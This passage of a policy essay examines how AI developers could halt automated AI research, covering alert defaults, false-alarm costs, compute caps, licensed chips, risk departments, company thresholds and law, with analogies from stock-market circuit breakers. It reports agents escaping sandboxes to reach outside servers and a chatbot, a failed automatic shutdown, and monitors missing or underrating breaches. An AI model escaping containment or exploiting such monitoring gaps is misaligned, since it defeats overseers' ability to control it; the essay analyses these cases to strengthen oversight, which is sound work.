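
Most importantly, the rule treats doubt as a reason to pause, whereas before August staff could just as easily let the work continue when in doubt. A technical report from OpenAI describes an alert on 27 June. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test whose agents were using an internal server to message each other and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped, and the agents kept using the server until it went down on 4 July.

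The new rule might not have changed that decision. On 27 June, staff had a fairly good idea of what the agents were doing and did not think it serious enough to stop. The rule helps in such a case only if "false alarm" means that the agents did not cross the boundary. If it can also mean that they crossed it but staff think this doesn't matter, staff could just as easily make the same decision today.

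OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but the company ran this check afterwards, when it knew what to look for. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI also acknowledges that it used hindsight to improve how well the monitor in its investigation found this kind of behaviour. It is much less clear how well the system would handle a new kind of trouble.

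The rule itself sets no condition for restarting work. OpenAI has promised to clarify who may pause work and who may approve its return. After the July incident, it went through the paused work one workload at a time and moved safety research to the more secure environments first. After the September escape, it said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Confidence is a weak restart condition because only OpenAI can say whether it is confident. The company also set firmer requirements, which were to confirm that its fixes worked and to complete more tests by simulated attackers.

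### Stopping or running when nobody answers

The system's default determines what happens when a serious alert goes out at three in the morning and no one responds. If the default is to keep running, the work continues until someone stops it, so a false alarm doesn't interrupt the night's work, but a real one doesn't either. The alternative is to stop the work unless someone decides that it may continue. One way to build this is to give each run a permission that expires after an hour unless the monitoring system renews it. The run then ends if the monitor crashes or loses its connection, instead of continuing unwatched.

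Under OpenAI's rule, responders who are unsure should stop the work, but it continues if they do nothing. In August, OpenAI was working on software to end tests automatically if the people paged did not respond within a short time. Its eventual goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

On 20 September an agent in a training run reached an outside chatbot from an environment that OpenAI meant to keep off the internet. An alert of the highest severity went out about 12 minutes after the chatbot's first reply, and a person began looking at it three minutes later, according to 机器之心's *OpenAI又停训了* (2026). By then OpenAI had set up an automatic mechanism to end the run, but it failed, and staff were confused about whether the run had stopped. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the run continued for another two and a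 half hours before someone ended it by hand. Under the 30-minute rule, it should have stopped about two hours earlier.

This is a single case, and the published accounts don't explain why the shutdown failed. But the result was nearly the opposite of what the defender of simple software in 2016 would have expected. The complicated monitor detected the problem within 15 minutes, while the part that only had to end a job did not work. Simple software is easy to inspect, but that helps only if somebody does it. The surest way is to trip the breaker on purpose from time to time and see whether the work stops.

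The case also shows a problem with designing a breaker to trip when nobody answers an alert. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI AI agent breaches internet-free sandbox, sends 20 web queries*, a reviewer acknowledged the alert on Slack within three minutes. If an acknowledgement is enough to switch off the timer, such a breaker would have let the run continue. It would be safer to keep the timer running until a person records a decision to continue, and to have the software check that the work has ended after a decision to stop.

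### False trips

Automatic stopping is a harder choice because alarms can be wrong. This example assumes that software checks each of 30,000 agents, about as many as were working on Anthropic's busiest internal platform in August 2026, once a day. It also assumes that each false alarm takes half an hour to clear up. All the error rates are invented.

| False alarms per check | False alarms a day | Staff time a day | Agent time lost if only the flagged agent stops | Agent time lost if all agents stop |
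|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 3 | 1.5 hours | 0.0002% | about 6% |
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 150 hours | 0.02% | most of it |

A detector that is right about harmless agents 99% of the time would still raise 300 false alarms a day, enough to occupy about 19 people full-time on eight-hour shifts. Those people would presumably start to clear alarms without looking very hard. Checking each agent every hour instead of once a day would multiply the false alarms by 24 if the error rate per check stayed the same.

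Real figures are scarce. LLMBase's *OpenAI coding agents monitoring system tracks chain of thought for misalignment* describes an earlier OpenAI system in which about 1,000 conversations set off moderate alerts that people had to review. This shows that the alerts create real work for reviewers, but it doesn't give a false-alarm rate, because some of the alerts may well have been justified.

The last two columns of the table matter more for the design than the error rate. With 300 false alarms a day, stopping only the flagged agent loses almost no output, while stopping every agent would nearly halt the platform. OpenAI already accepts automatic stops on a small scale. Its guide for software developers, *Misalignment monitoring*, describes a monitor that can end a customer's conversation on its own and warns that it may flag legitimate activity. The customer can start another conversation,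 but a needless halt to a large training run leaves many chips idle.

Whether to stop by default when nobody answers can be put as a comparison of costs. Let *p* be the share of alarms that are real, *D* the damage if a real one goes unattended, and *C* the cost of a needless halt. Stopping by default is worth it if

pD > (1 − p)C

Suppose there is one real emergency every 30 days. With 3 false alarms a day, staff see 90 false alarms for each real one, so halting work at every alarm is worthwhile if an unattended emergency does more damage than 90 needless halts. With 300 false alarms a day, the emergency has to do more damage than 9,000 needless halts. Almost any serious incident does more damage than stopping one agent for half an hour, but a company would want a much better detector before letting the software stop all research automatically.

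This favours a graded system, in which software stops small things by itself and people decide about large ones. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a commercial product from MuleSoft, a subsidiary of the software company Salesforce, that lets an operator halt one request, a session, an agent or a whole company account. OpenAI is building tools to halt tests by type of workload, type of agent or task. But the stops that disrupt little enough to be automated also hardly affect the development loop, since halting one agent leaves 29,999 others carrying on with the research.

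A laboratory that makes its detector less sensitive will have fewer false trips but more missed ones. Published tests suggest that monitors already miss a good deal, including about half of the malicious behaviour in one of Anthropic's tests, according to Axios. After the September escape, OpenAI found earlier cases in which agents had reached outside services and its monitoring had rated some of them too low. Mediafax reports that this was partly because some assessments treated agents as contained when they failed to get the information they wanted, even though their requests had left the closed environment. Under a rule like OpenAI's, only the most severe alerts page anybody, so the 30 minutes never start if an alert is rated too low.

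### Caps on compute and on agents

A cap on the number of chips that research jobs can use avoids most of these problems because nobody has to interpret anything. The scheduling software that already assigns jobs to chips in a large cluster can enforce the cap by adding up the chips research jobs are using and making new jobs wait once the total reaches the limit. This is the closest equivalent in AI development to the order-size filter of 2016. Because the cap applies to the total, it also deals with the critic's objection, since two half-sized jobs use as much of the allowance as one large one.

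No AI developer appears to have published such a cap for its own research. The closest statement is from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wrote in September 2026 that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". His statement doesn't specify what would be measured, what the limit would be or who would lift it. OpenAI had already done something similar in August, when it held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run and let smaller ones continue.

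A fixed cap on compute also becomes looser over time. In Anthropic's video for prospective shareholders, transcribed by the software developer and AI blogger Willison (2026), co-founder Tom Brown describes what the company calls compute multipliers, which are discoveries that get more out of the same chips. With a fourfold multiplier, a model that used to need 100 units of compute needs only 25. If a rule halves a laboratory's research compute and its researchers then find one fourfold multiplier, they can do twice as much as before the cut. Brown also says that multipliers build on each other. He expects Claude to find them entirely by itself one day, in which case the strongest effect of the loop would be to undo the cap.

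The compute limit could fall as efficiency rises, or the rule could count effective compute, which is physical compute times the efficiency multipliers. Either would require someone to estimate the multipliers. The people who know them best work for the company under the cap and have a reason to report low numbers. A cap on the number of agents is weaker still, because one agent may use far more compute than another, and a company could stay under the limit by running fewer agents that each do more.

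A cap also applies regardless of what the work is, so nearly every job it delays is a false trip. It would miss the kind of event that alarms are meant to catch. The agent that got out in September sent at least 20 queries to the outside chatbot, which used a negligible amount of compute. A cap therefore can't replace an alarm, but it can hold back the whole volume of research, which stopping individual agents can't, and it can do so without anyone having to respond to an alert.

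### A bar on using the newest model for research

Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, suggested a different rule in June 2026, which Willison quotes. The laboratory with the top-ranked model would have to agree not to use it for work on frontier AI, while everyone else would have access to it. Howard argued that the frontier then can't advance "by definition", and that the rule would also keep the leader from becoming too powerful. He doesn't want to slow the loop himself, and thinks AI that improves AI should be open to as many people as possible. But he argued that a company that wants to slow the loop, and has the best model, should start by restricting its own use of that model.

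This is quite strong as a point about consistency, because Anthropic was then using its best model for its own research and had just introduced hidden limits on how well its new models would help outsiders build competing ones. It withdrew the limits after an outcry from researchers.

This design is less convincing as a circuit breaker. The leading laboratory can continue more slowly with its previous model, while the others can use the best model in the world to catch up. Once one of them moves ahead, the restriction applies to that laboratory instead, and the old leader is free to use the new best model. The frontier could advance quite steadily as the laboratories take turns in the lead.

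The earlier example of two linked laboratories shows roughly how easily this could happen. Removing one laboratory's own loop brought the network barely below the threshold. Howard's rule would remove the leader's loop for the newest model, but it would also increase what the follower gains from the leader. If that transfer rises from 0.4 to 0.5, the reproduction number returns to exactly 1, and with any further increase, small gains grow again. These values are invented, but they suggest that the access Howard wants for everyone else could cancel most of the slowdown. A bar on the newest model without shared access would slow the loop more, but it would also concentrate power more. Anthropic's 14-day rule is a short bar of this kind.

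The trigger also needs some work, because different tests rank models differently and public rankings leave out models that a company has trained but not released, which are the ones it might be using for research. "Frontier research" is also hard to separate from engineers' other uses of a model, though it can be done. Anthropic's withdrawn limits relied on software that recognised requests about building frontier models, and the company expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of its traffic. Inside a laboratory, such requests would be a large part of everyday work, so whoever defined frontier research would also decide how much of that work the rule affected.

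### Chips that need a licence

All the controls so far run on computers the AI company controls, so the company can switch them off. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed building the control into the hardware. Its "secure, governable" chip would run only with a valid operating licence, which a regulator, for instance, could decline to issue or renew.

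Licensed chips would stop by default, because a chip does nothing without a licence, even if nobody notices the problem. The check is simple enough to satisfy the defender of 2016. This is the only one of the designs that would let somebody outside the company stop the work without the company's help.

The idea was still only a proposal when Axios described it in 2026, after OpenAI had revised its response to alarms. Versions of the technology exist, but CNAS says they would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. Countries with access to advanced AI chips would also have to coordinate so that every such chip has the mechanism. If only some do, the chips without it become more valuable.

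Licences are also very blunt. The same chips can run AI research, answer customers' questions and test models for safety, and a chip can't distinguish between these uses. Withdrawing a licence could therefore shut down a hospital's software along with a training run, so any regulator would hesitate to do it. A false trip could be far more expensive than one at a single laboratory, and anyone who stole the power to issue licences could cause one deliberately or keep forbidden work going. A licence that limits how many chips may work together would be more precise but more complicated to design and check.

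Even after everyone agreed to the mechanism, it would take time to have much effect, assuming it is impractical to add it to chips already in use. Suppose all new chips have it from a certain day on, and the world's AI compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes for a single laboratory. If none of the old chips wear out, they make up half of the total after six months and a sixteenth after two years. But they still provide as much compute as the world had on the first day, which was enough to train every model built until then.

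## Departments with the power to stop, and the written rules they apply

Software can end a run, but people decide which runs it monitors, what counts as an alarm and when work may resume. Inside a company, those decisions depend on who reports to whom. An engineer whose bonus depends on the next model may well judge an alarm differently from a colleague whose pay does not, and most designs for risk-control units are meant to separate these two roles. The designs mostly come from other industries.

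### Builders, risk managers and auditors

The best-known arrangement is the three lines of defence. The people who build a product manage its day-to-day risks, a risk department advises and challenges them, and internal auditors check both and report to the board. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% said their organisation worked this way. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, described how the arrangement could work at an AI developer. He found no public evidence that big technology companies or AI laboratories had adopted it at the time.

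In his version, the researcher who leads a project is responsible for its risks, and that responsibility extends up to the executive in charge of research. A chief risk officer heads the risk department and reports to the chief executive and to a risk committee of the board. The department's staff write procedures, supply legal or technical expertise that the researchers lack, and count things like incidents. The auditors work independently of management and report directly to the board. They might hire a red team (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) or look for ways around a safety policy.

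That direct line matters because outside directors work part-time and otherwise depend on what the executives tell them. The board can also replace the chief executive, which no risk officer can do.

But none of these departments can stop a training run. Schuett counts company lawyers as part of the risk function only if they advise and have no decision-making power. A laboratory that copied the three-lines-of-defence model exactly would get better advice and better-informed directors, but no circuit breaker. It would have to add a written power to halt work.

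Critics in other industries have found that risk staff tend to adopt the attitudes of the profit-seekers they work beside, and often know less than the people they are supposed to challenge. They may also fail to notice that they see only what the builders choose to show them. This last problem looks especially serious in AI research, where the builders design the tests, run them and decide which results to write up.

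Schuett found no good study of whether the arrangement as a whole reduces risk, though some research on banks links stronger risk departments to lower risk. The evidence for internal audit is slightly better. In a survey of managers at 37 multinational companies in Germany, those whose units had been audited perceived a greater fall in risk than those whose units had not. But this is evidence about perceptions, from companies very unlike an AI laboratory.

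### A stop by any employee, and evaluators from outside

Stop-work authority lets any worker halt a job that looks dangerous, without asking a manager and without being punished. US rules for offshore oil and gas platforms require operators to grant this authority. The operator must also name a person who decides when the danger is over, and must record the decision to resume in writing. This is quite close to a circuit breaker, since it has a trigger, a stop and someone who may restart the work.

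It suits dangers that a worker can see on the spot, such as a gas leak. An engineer who notices an agent leaving its closed environment is in a similar position, and ending that one job costs little. Whether a large training run is producing a model with hidden faults is much harder to see, and one mistaken employee could leave a great many chips idle. I would therefore expect

 stop-work authority to help much more with single jobs than with whole runs.

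Anthropic's employees have a weaker right. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), they can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously. The company promises to investigate, protect them from retaliation and update the board every quarter, but work continues during the investigation.

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a laboratory with roughly an employee's access. Amodei (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026) writes that Anthropic has begun working with some, and he wants legislation to require them. METR's assessment, a separate project, gives an idea of what outsiders can see. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, its own estimates of progress and interviews with researchers. Anthropic could redact anything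 that wasn't public. In return, METR could disclose that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them.

Employee-level access does not let embedded evaluators veto a training run, so their main power is to embarrass the company. That power could be considerable if they are free to publish, but it depends on the company continuing to give them access.

| Structure | Who appoints it | What it sees | What it can stop | Who can overrule it |
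|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk department | management | what the builders report, plus its own checks | nothing, unless the company adds this power | the chief executive |
| Internal audit | the company, under the board's oversight | the work of builders and risk staff | nothing directly, but it can alert the board | the board |
| Stop-work authority | nobody, since every worker has it | the worker's own job | that job | the person named to decide on restarting |
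| Embedded evaluators | the company, at present | roughly what an employee sees | nothing directly | the company, which can ignore their advice |

### Who decides at the three companies

Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer who approves decisions to develop or deploy models, reviews major contracts and interprets the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. The officer and the chief executive jointly make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is good enough and what the company does next. Since both must approve, the officer seems to have a veto on paper, but the policy has no rule for settling disagreements between them.

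The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's directors and has no financial stake in the company, normally learn of the decision afterwards. They must approve it in advance only if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger that rivals' models already pose. This exception is sensible because a company can nearly always use its rivals' conduct as an excuse. The Trust can also demand an outside review of a risk report, and it must approve the reviewers.

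OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group made up of its own staff. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, the group makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and the board can reverse the decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process. When Delaware's attorney general allowed OpenAI to restructure in October 2025, one condition was that this committee could halt the release of a model even if the company's own thresholds permitted it. This gives people who do not report to the chief executive the power to stop a release, but not to stop training.

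Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet and has no independent board. Its February 2025 safety framework assigned internal councils, such as an AGI Safety Council, to review its response plans.

The boards' roles have become clearer. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes an earlier stage, when the developers had said only that they intended to explore oversight by boards or third parties. But apart from the Anthropic officer's apparent veto, none of these arrangements lets a department stop a training run that the chief executive wants to continue.

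### The written triggers for AI that speeds up AI research

All three companies have written thresholds for AI that takes over or accelerates AI research, but what follows when a model reaches one differs greatly between companies. The OpenAI entries in the table come from its April 2025 framework, and the Google DeepMind entries from its September 2025 framework. The security levels use the 1-to-5 scale of the research organisation RAND.

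| Company | Trigger | What must follow |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress doubles, plausibly because of AI | security research, logging, alignment tests, red-teaming and risk reports; a delay only in certain competitive situations |
| OpenAI, "High" | AI helps every researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would | stronger security |
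| OpenAI, "Critical" | AI is a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | use of AI has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | security level 3; a safety case before release or large-scale internal use |
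| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | security level 4; the same safety case |

Only OpenAI's Critical level includes a halt to development, and that halt may come very late. One condition is a pace of about four weeks per model generation, a fifth of the 2024 time. If that pace has to last for three months before the condition is met, about three generations will have been completed by then. The other condition, a superhuman research scientist, could be met earlier, but deciding when an AI has become one takes far more judgement. OpenAI also decides for itself when its safeguards are adequate. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described this framework as the foundation of its approach, but by August it was rewriting its safety rules, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’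 Cyber Threshold* (2026).

Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough to meet Anthropic's threshold of doubled progress. Suppose that in a normal year compute triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined 9-fold gain. Doubled progress then means two normal years of gains in one, which is 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

In July 2026 Anthropic also clarified that the threshold does not count an acceleration that other factors cancel out. If AI made research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, but progress stayed level because discoveries were getting harder, that would not meet the threshold. Anthropic reasons that such a trend might simply continue. The exclusion is fair for a trigger meant to catch a takeoff, but it lets a laboratory become almost wholly dependent on AI researchers without reaching the threshold by this route.

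The company's earlier threshold was for AI that could do the work of an entry-level researcher. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to explain in writing the main risks from misaligned goals and what it had done about them. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it liked. It wrote a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. A common weakness of capability triggers is that measurement becomes less precise as a model gets close to the threshold.

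Anthropic met the threshold for the current trigger on 10 November 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a stock-market filing in which the company says it has met the threshold, based on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress. The day before, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true because one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is heading.

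Some of the measures the threshold requires were already in place. Anthropic had launched its security research projects by April, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met its red-teaming goal on 6 October, almost three months early. That goal was to find ways past the filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, so meeting it does very little to control the development loop.

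Anthropic must get an outside review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a model that crosses the threshold. If the company as a whole has crossed it but no single model has, that duty might not apply yet.

Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* reports that trading in Anthropic's shares was due to begin on 19 November. Companies can be liable for misleading investors, and this may have been a stronger reason for candour in the announcement than anything in the safety policy.

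### Anthropic's withdrawn pledge to pause

Before February 2026, Anthropic had committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. But the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to use interim measures that brought the risk down to an acceptable level if it could not put the required safeguards in place immediately.

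The rewrite of 24 February 2026 dropped the unconditional commitment. Anthropic argued that the overall danger depends on every developer. If a careful company paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic replaced it with two conditional commitments to delay. Anthropic will delay as needed if it has, or is about to have, a model that crosses the research threshold and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. This commitment lasts only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. If it instead has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make a strong argument for their safety, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good.

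Neither commitment applies if several companies are close together and at least one has weak protections, which seems to be the most likely situation. In April Anthropic added that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate, but every company already has that freedom.

GovAI, an Oxford research centre on AI governance, gives a mixed verdict in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It prefers honesty about constraints to commitments that nobody would keep, and it welcomes the new reports, though they still rely largely on the company's own account. It worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Others were angrier. In the LessWrong forum's discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commenter recalled Anthropic employees saying that the old policy was an explicit commitment and that he should hold the company to it. In *Anthropic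 Versus Anthropic*, thezvi reports a similar complaint from the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, who lists the change among several signs that the company is not acting on its warnings.

Anthropic is probably right that a pause by one laboratory would achieve little. In the earlier example of two linked laboratories, even removing one laboratory's own loop barely brought the pair below the threshold. But every laboratory can make this argument, and if they all accept it, none will stop. A rule fixed in advance is meant to apply even once stopping requires a large sacrifice, and Anthropic changed this one before it had to make that sacrifice.

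### A safety case before training continues

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring a safety case before a frontier training run continues. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Under the proposal, a run would stop unless somebody shows that it is safe, whereas now it usually continues unless somebody shows that it is dangerous.

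A safety case needs a scope, a standard of what counts as safe enough, an argument that the system meets it, and evidence for each step. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to development as well as deployment, and counts training and fine-tuning as development. For a training run, the main claim could be that continuing to the next checkpoint gives the model no realistic chance to cause serious harm. The argument might go like this:

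1. The model can't reach anything outside its training environment.
2. If it does, the monitoring will detect it within minutes.
3. If the monitoring detects it, the run will stop.
4. The model is too weak to do irreversible damage before then.

Each step needs its own evidence. For the third, this could be a deliberate test of the shutdown. In OpenAI's September escape, the first and third steps failed while the second roughly held. A serious attempt to write the case might have exposed the faulty shutdown beforehand.

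Anthropic thinks that once AI automates research, a developer should have to make a much more ambitious argument. It would have to show that neither outsiders, including states, nor employees, including the chief executive, could use the models to cause a catastrophe. It would also have to show that the models either have not picked up dangerous goals or are unlikely to act on them. By then AI might have produced much of the evidence, so Anthropic wants developers to consider whether the models have manipulated it.

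Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, OpenAI documents why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might undermine that justification. Those conditions would make good triggers, because the company writes them down before it knows whether they will be inconvenient. But while the framework states that OpenAI doesn't deploy a model with unacceptable risks, it has no matching rule that ends the model's training.

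Feakins and colleagues want to rethink the foundations of AI safety cases. Safety cases have a long history in safety-critical industries, but they may be difficult to use during training because their definition assumes a particular system and context. A model in training keeps changing, so a case that was sound last week may no longer describe the current model. The case would need to be renewed at checkpoints, perhaps whenever the model's capability has grown by an agreed amount.

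The other difficulty, an older one, is that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, as the safety engineer Nancy Leveson has argued. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 inquiry into the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft, which killed 14 people, found that its safety case had become a paperwork exercise, largely because those involved assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. A company with a very expensive run under way has an even stronger reason to assume this. The value of a safety case therefore depends on who can reject it. As long as OpenAI judges its own, the proposal adds work and perhaps makes the company somewhat more honest, but it doesn't make the review much more independent.

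### What the law adds

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers and send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation. The law sets no conditions under which a developer must stop work.

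Since the companies write the frameworks, they also largely choose what the state can enforce. OpenAI uses the *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under the law and keeps the *Preparedness Framework* separate. The legal framework covers smaller disasters, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident, while the *Preparedness Framework* covers thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. But the rule that halts development at the Critical level is in the *Preparedness Framework*. Anthropic also keeps its legal duties in a separate framework. Internal deployment matters most for the development loop, but according to Calvin that framework has no binding provisions on it.

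Illinois will require audits from 2028, which should make it harder for a company to quietly ignore its own rules. Anthropic already promises a third-party review about once a year, but it covers only whether the company followed its procedures, not whether the results were safe. Schuett warns that outside audits usually cover a single point in time. If new models finish training every few weeks, such an audit is soon out of date.

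The European Union has the strongest powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information from developers, test their models, require them to reduce serious risks, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more. However, the EU's AI Act largely exempts research and development done before a model goes on the market. The Commission can therefore make a dangerous model much less profitable, but it would struggle to stop a company from using that model privately to build the next one.

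Anthropic and OpenAI are Delaware companies, so their directors can be personally liable if they make no good-faith effort to monitor the company's central risks, or if they knowingly ignore warnings. In 2019 Delaware's supreme court allowed a lawsuit against the directors of the ice-cream maker Blue Bell, whose board had no system for overseeing food safety before a listeria outbreak killed three people. An AI company's board that never asked about loss of control might be in a similar position. But courts rarely second-guess directors who were properly informed and decided to carry on, so the duty gives a board more reason to hear from the auditors than to halt a run. Both companies are also public benefit corporations, whose directors may weigh the public interest against profit, which legally allows them to stop a run but doesn't require them to.

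The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026, covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. This structure resembles the three lines of defence, except that the auditor is outside the company. Amodei reads the accord as support for something like embedded evaluators. But it is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

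Both leading companies have asked for more regulation. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) commits OpenAI to pushing for mandatory national safety requirements based on capability, and Amodei's outline for legislation includes speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. No American law yet gives anyone outside a laboratory clear power to interrupt its development loop.

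### Reluctant insiders and late outsiders

One objection to a risk-control unit is that it will never stop a profitable run, because the people who pay it can also overrule it. The rules described above strongly support this objection, since management makes the final decision in most cases and the boards usually see those decisions afterwards. Laboratories did halt work in 2026, but management ordered those halts, so they don't show that a unit could have forced one on an unwilling chief executive.

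METR's experience suggests that the usual objection, that outsiders know too little to judge in time, is only partly right. Five days after METR published its view that Anthropic had plausibly crossed the research threshold, the company announced that it had. The timing doesn't prove that METR changed anyone's mind, because Anthropic gave a different reason and had already said that its own analysis was coming.

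METR's view of the models as of 15 July appeared on 5 November, 113 days later, and by then three more models had finished training. Anthropic's own timetable allows a longer delay, of roughly eight months. It publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering its models as of a date up to 30 days earlier. If it starts using a model internally the day after that date, the next report may be seven months away. Reviewers then receive the report within about a week and have another 30 days to comment. If Anthropic judges that the model poses significantly greater risks, it must publish an analysis within 30 days, but no outsider has to check it.

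A better arrangement would let the head of the risk-control unit halt work alone but require an outsider's consent to restart it. Insiders can stop work quickly because they see it happen, but outsiders are better placed to decide whether it should resume because they do not profit from it. If the outsider were slow to decide, the delay would extend the halt rather than let dangerous work continue.

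The drawback is that insiders may hesitate to order a halt if they can't end it themselves. One remedy is to let the unit halt a run for, say, three days on its own authority and involve outsiders only if it wants a longer halt. A trigger that needs no judgement, such as the end of a training run, also spares employees from having to defy their boss. It would also help if only the board could dismiss the head of the unit, and if that person's pay did not depend on release dates. A company could adopt all of these measures now, but its board could repeal them just as quickly unless the law prevented it.

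## What finance and nuclear power learned from automatic halts and independent risk control

Stock exchanges have used circuit breakers since 1988, and nuclear reactors have had automatic shutdowns for even longer. Both industries have had halts that worked, halts that were unnecessary and halts that failed. Banks provide the closest thing to a test of independent risk departments. This evidence applies to AI development only by analogy, and the analogy is much better for some features than for others.

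| Device | Trigger | What stops | For how long | Who can bind every competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US market-wide halt | the S&P 500 share index falls 7%, 13% or 20% below the previous day's close | all trading in US shares and share options | 15 minutes, or the rest of the day at 20% | the securities regulator, through rules common to all exchanges |
| Broker's pre-trade limit | an order or a running total exceeds a preset amount | that broker's orders | until the total is back under the limit | the securities regulator |
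| Reactor trip | power, pressure or temperature leaves its permitted range | the chain reaction | hours to days | the national nuclear regulator |
| Bank risk department | the staff's judgement | whatever the bank lets it stop | no set time | bank regulators |

### Halting a whole market

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, fell 22.6% in one day. Parts of the market stopped working as buyers disappeared and systems failed. The presidential commission that investigated the crash concluded that planned halts would be far better than these unplanned ones. The exchanges agreed and in 1988 adopted a one-hour halt if the Dow fell 250 points and a two-hour halt if it fell 400. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), written by the exchanges, the brokers' self-regulator and advisers from trading firms, describes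 what happened next.

The thresholds were set in points, so as the index rose, a smaller percentage fall could trip the breaker. In 1988, a fall of 250 points was 12% of the index. The exchanges had raised the lower threshold to 350 points by the time the breaker first tripped, on 27 October 1997, but that was a fall of only about 4.5%. The market had fallen that far on 11 earlier days since 1945. Trading resumed after half an hour, prices dropped another 200 points in 24 minutes, and a second trip closed the market for the day. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, found little evidence that buyers had run out, so this was probably a false trip.

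The exchanges then switched to percentages and set the lowest threshold at 10%. On 6 May 2010 the Dow fell about 9% in a quarter of an hour and recovered within minutes. Some shares briefly traded for one cent, but the breaker never tripped. This time the threshold had been too high, and in 2012 the exchanges moved to today's 7%, 13% and 20%.

Those thresholds got their first real use at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. The 7% breaker tripped four times in ten days.

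| Date in March 2020 | Halt began | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9:34:13 | −8.01% | −7.6% |
| 12 | 9:35:44 | −9.58% | −9.5% |
| 16 | 9:30:01 | −12.18% | −12% |
| 18 | 12:56:17 | −9.83% | −5.2% |

The Working Group concluded that the halts calmed the market and did no harm. Every share in the S&P 500 was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt, and prices then varied less from second to second. DerivSource, a derivatives news site, reports that a study by the exchanges' global trade group also found that selling pressure eased after the halts. Both findings come from people who run or use the exchanges, and neither can show what prices would have done without a halt. In *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, Vereckey interviews the finance professor Hui Chen, who saw no obvious signs of dysfunction that month and thinks the market would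 probably have been fine without the halts.

Halting all the markets at once was difficult, even after three decades of planning. The main futures exchange had to stop trading manually after learning of each halt on a conference call. That took about a minute each time, during which about 4,400 contracts were traded. Options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades that arrived after the halts. The industry tests the circuit breaker four times a year, a practice any AI laboratory could copy.

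Circuit-breaker thresholds set in index points became too sensitive as the market grew. A fixed cap on compute would become too loose as algorithms improve, because developers could do more with the same compute. Both kinds of limit need repeated recalibration, and the exchanges needed four main sets of thresholds in 24 years to arrive at the present ones. The exchanges could learn by trial and error because a needless halt does little harm and markets recover from most failures to halt, but it's much less clear that AI developers would get as many tries.

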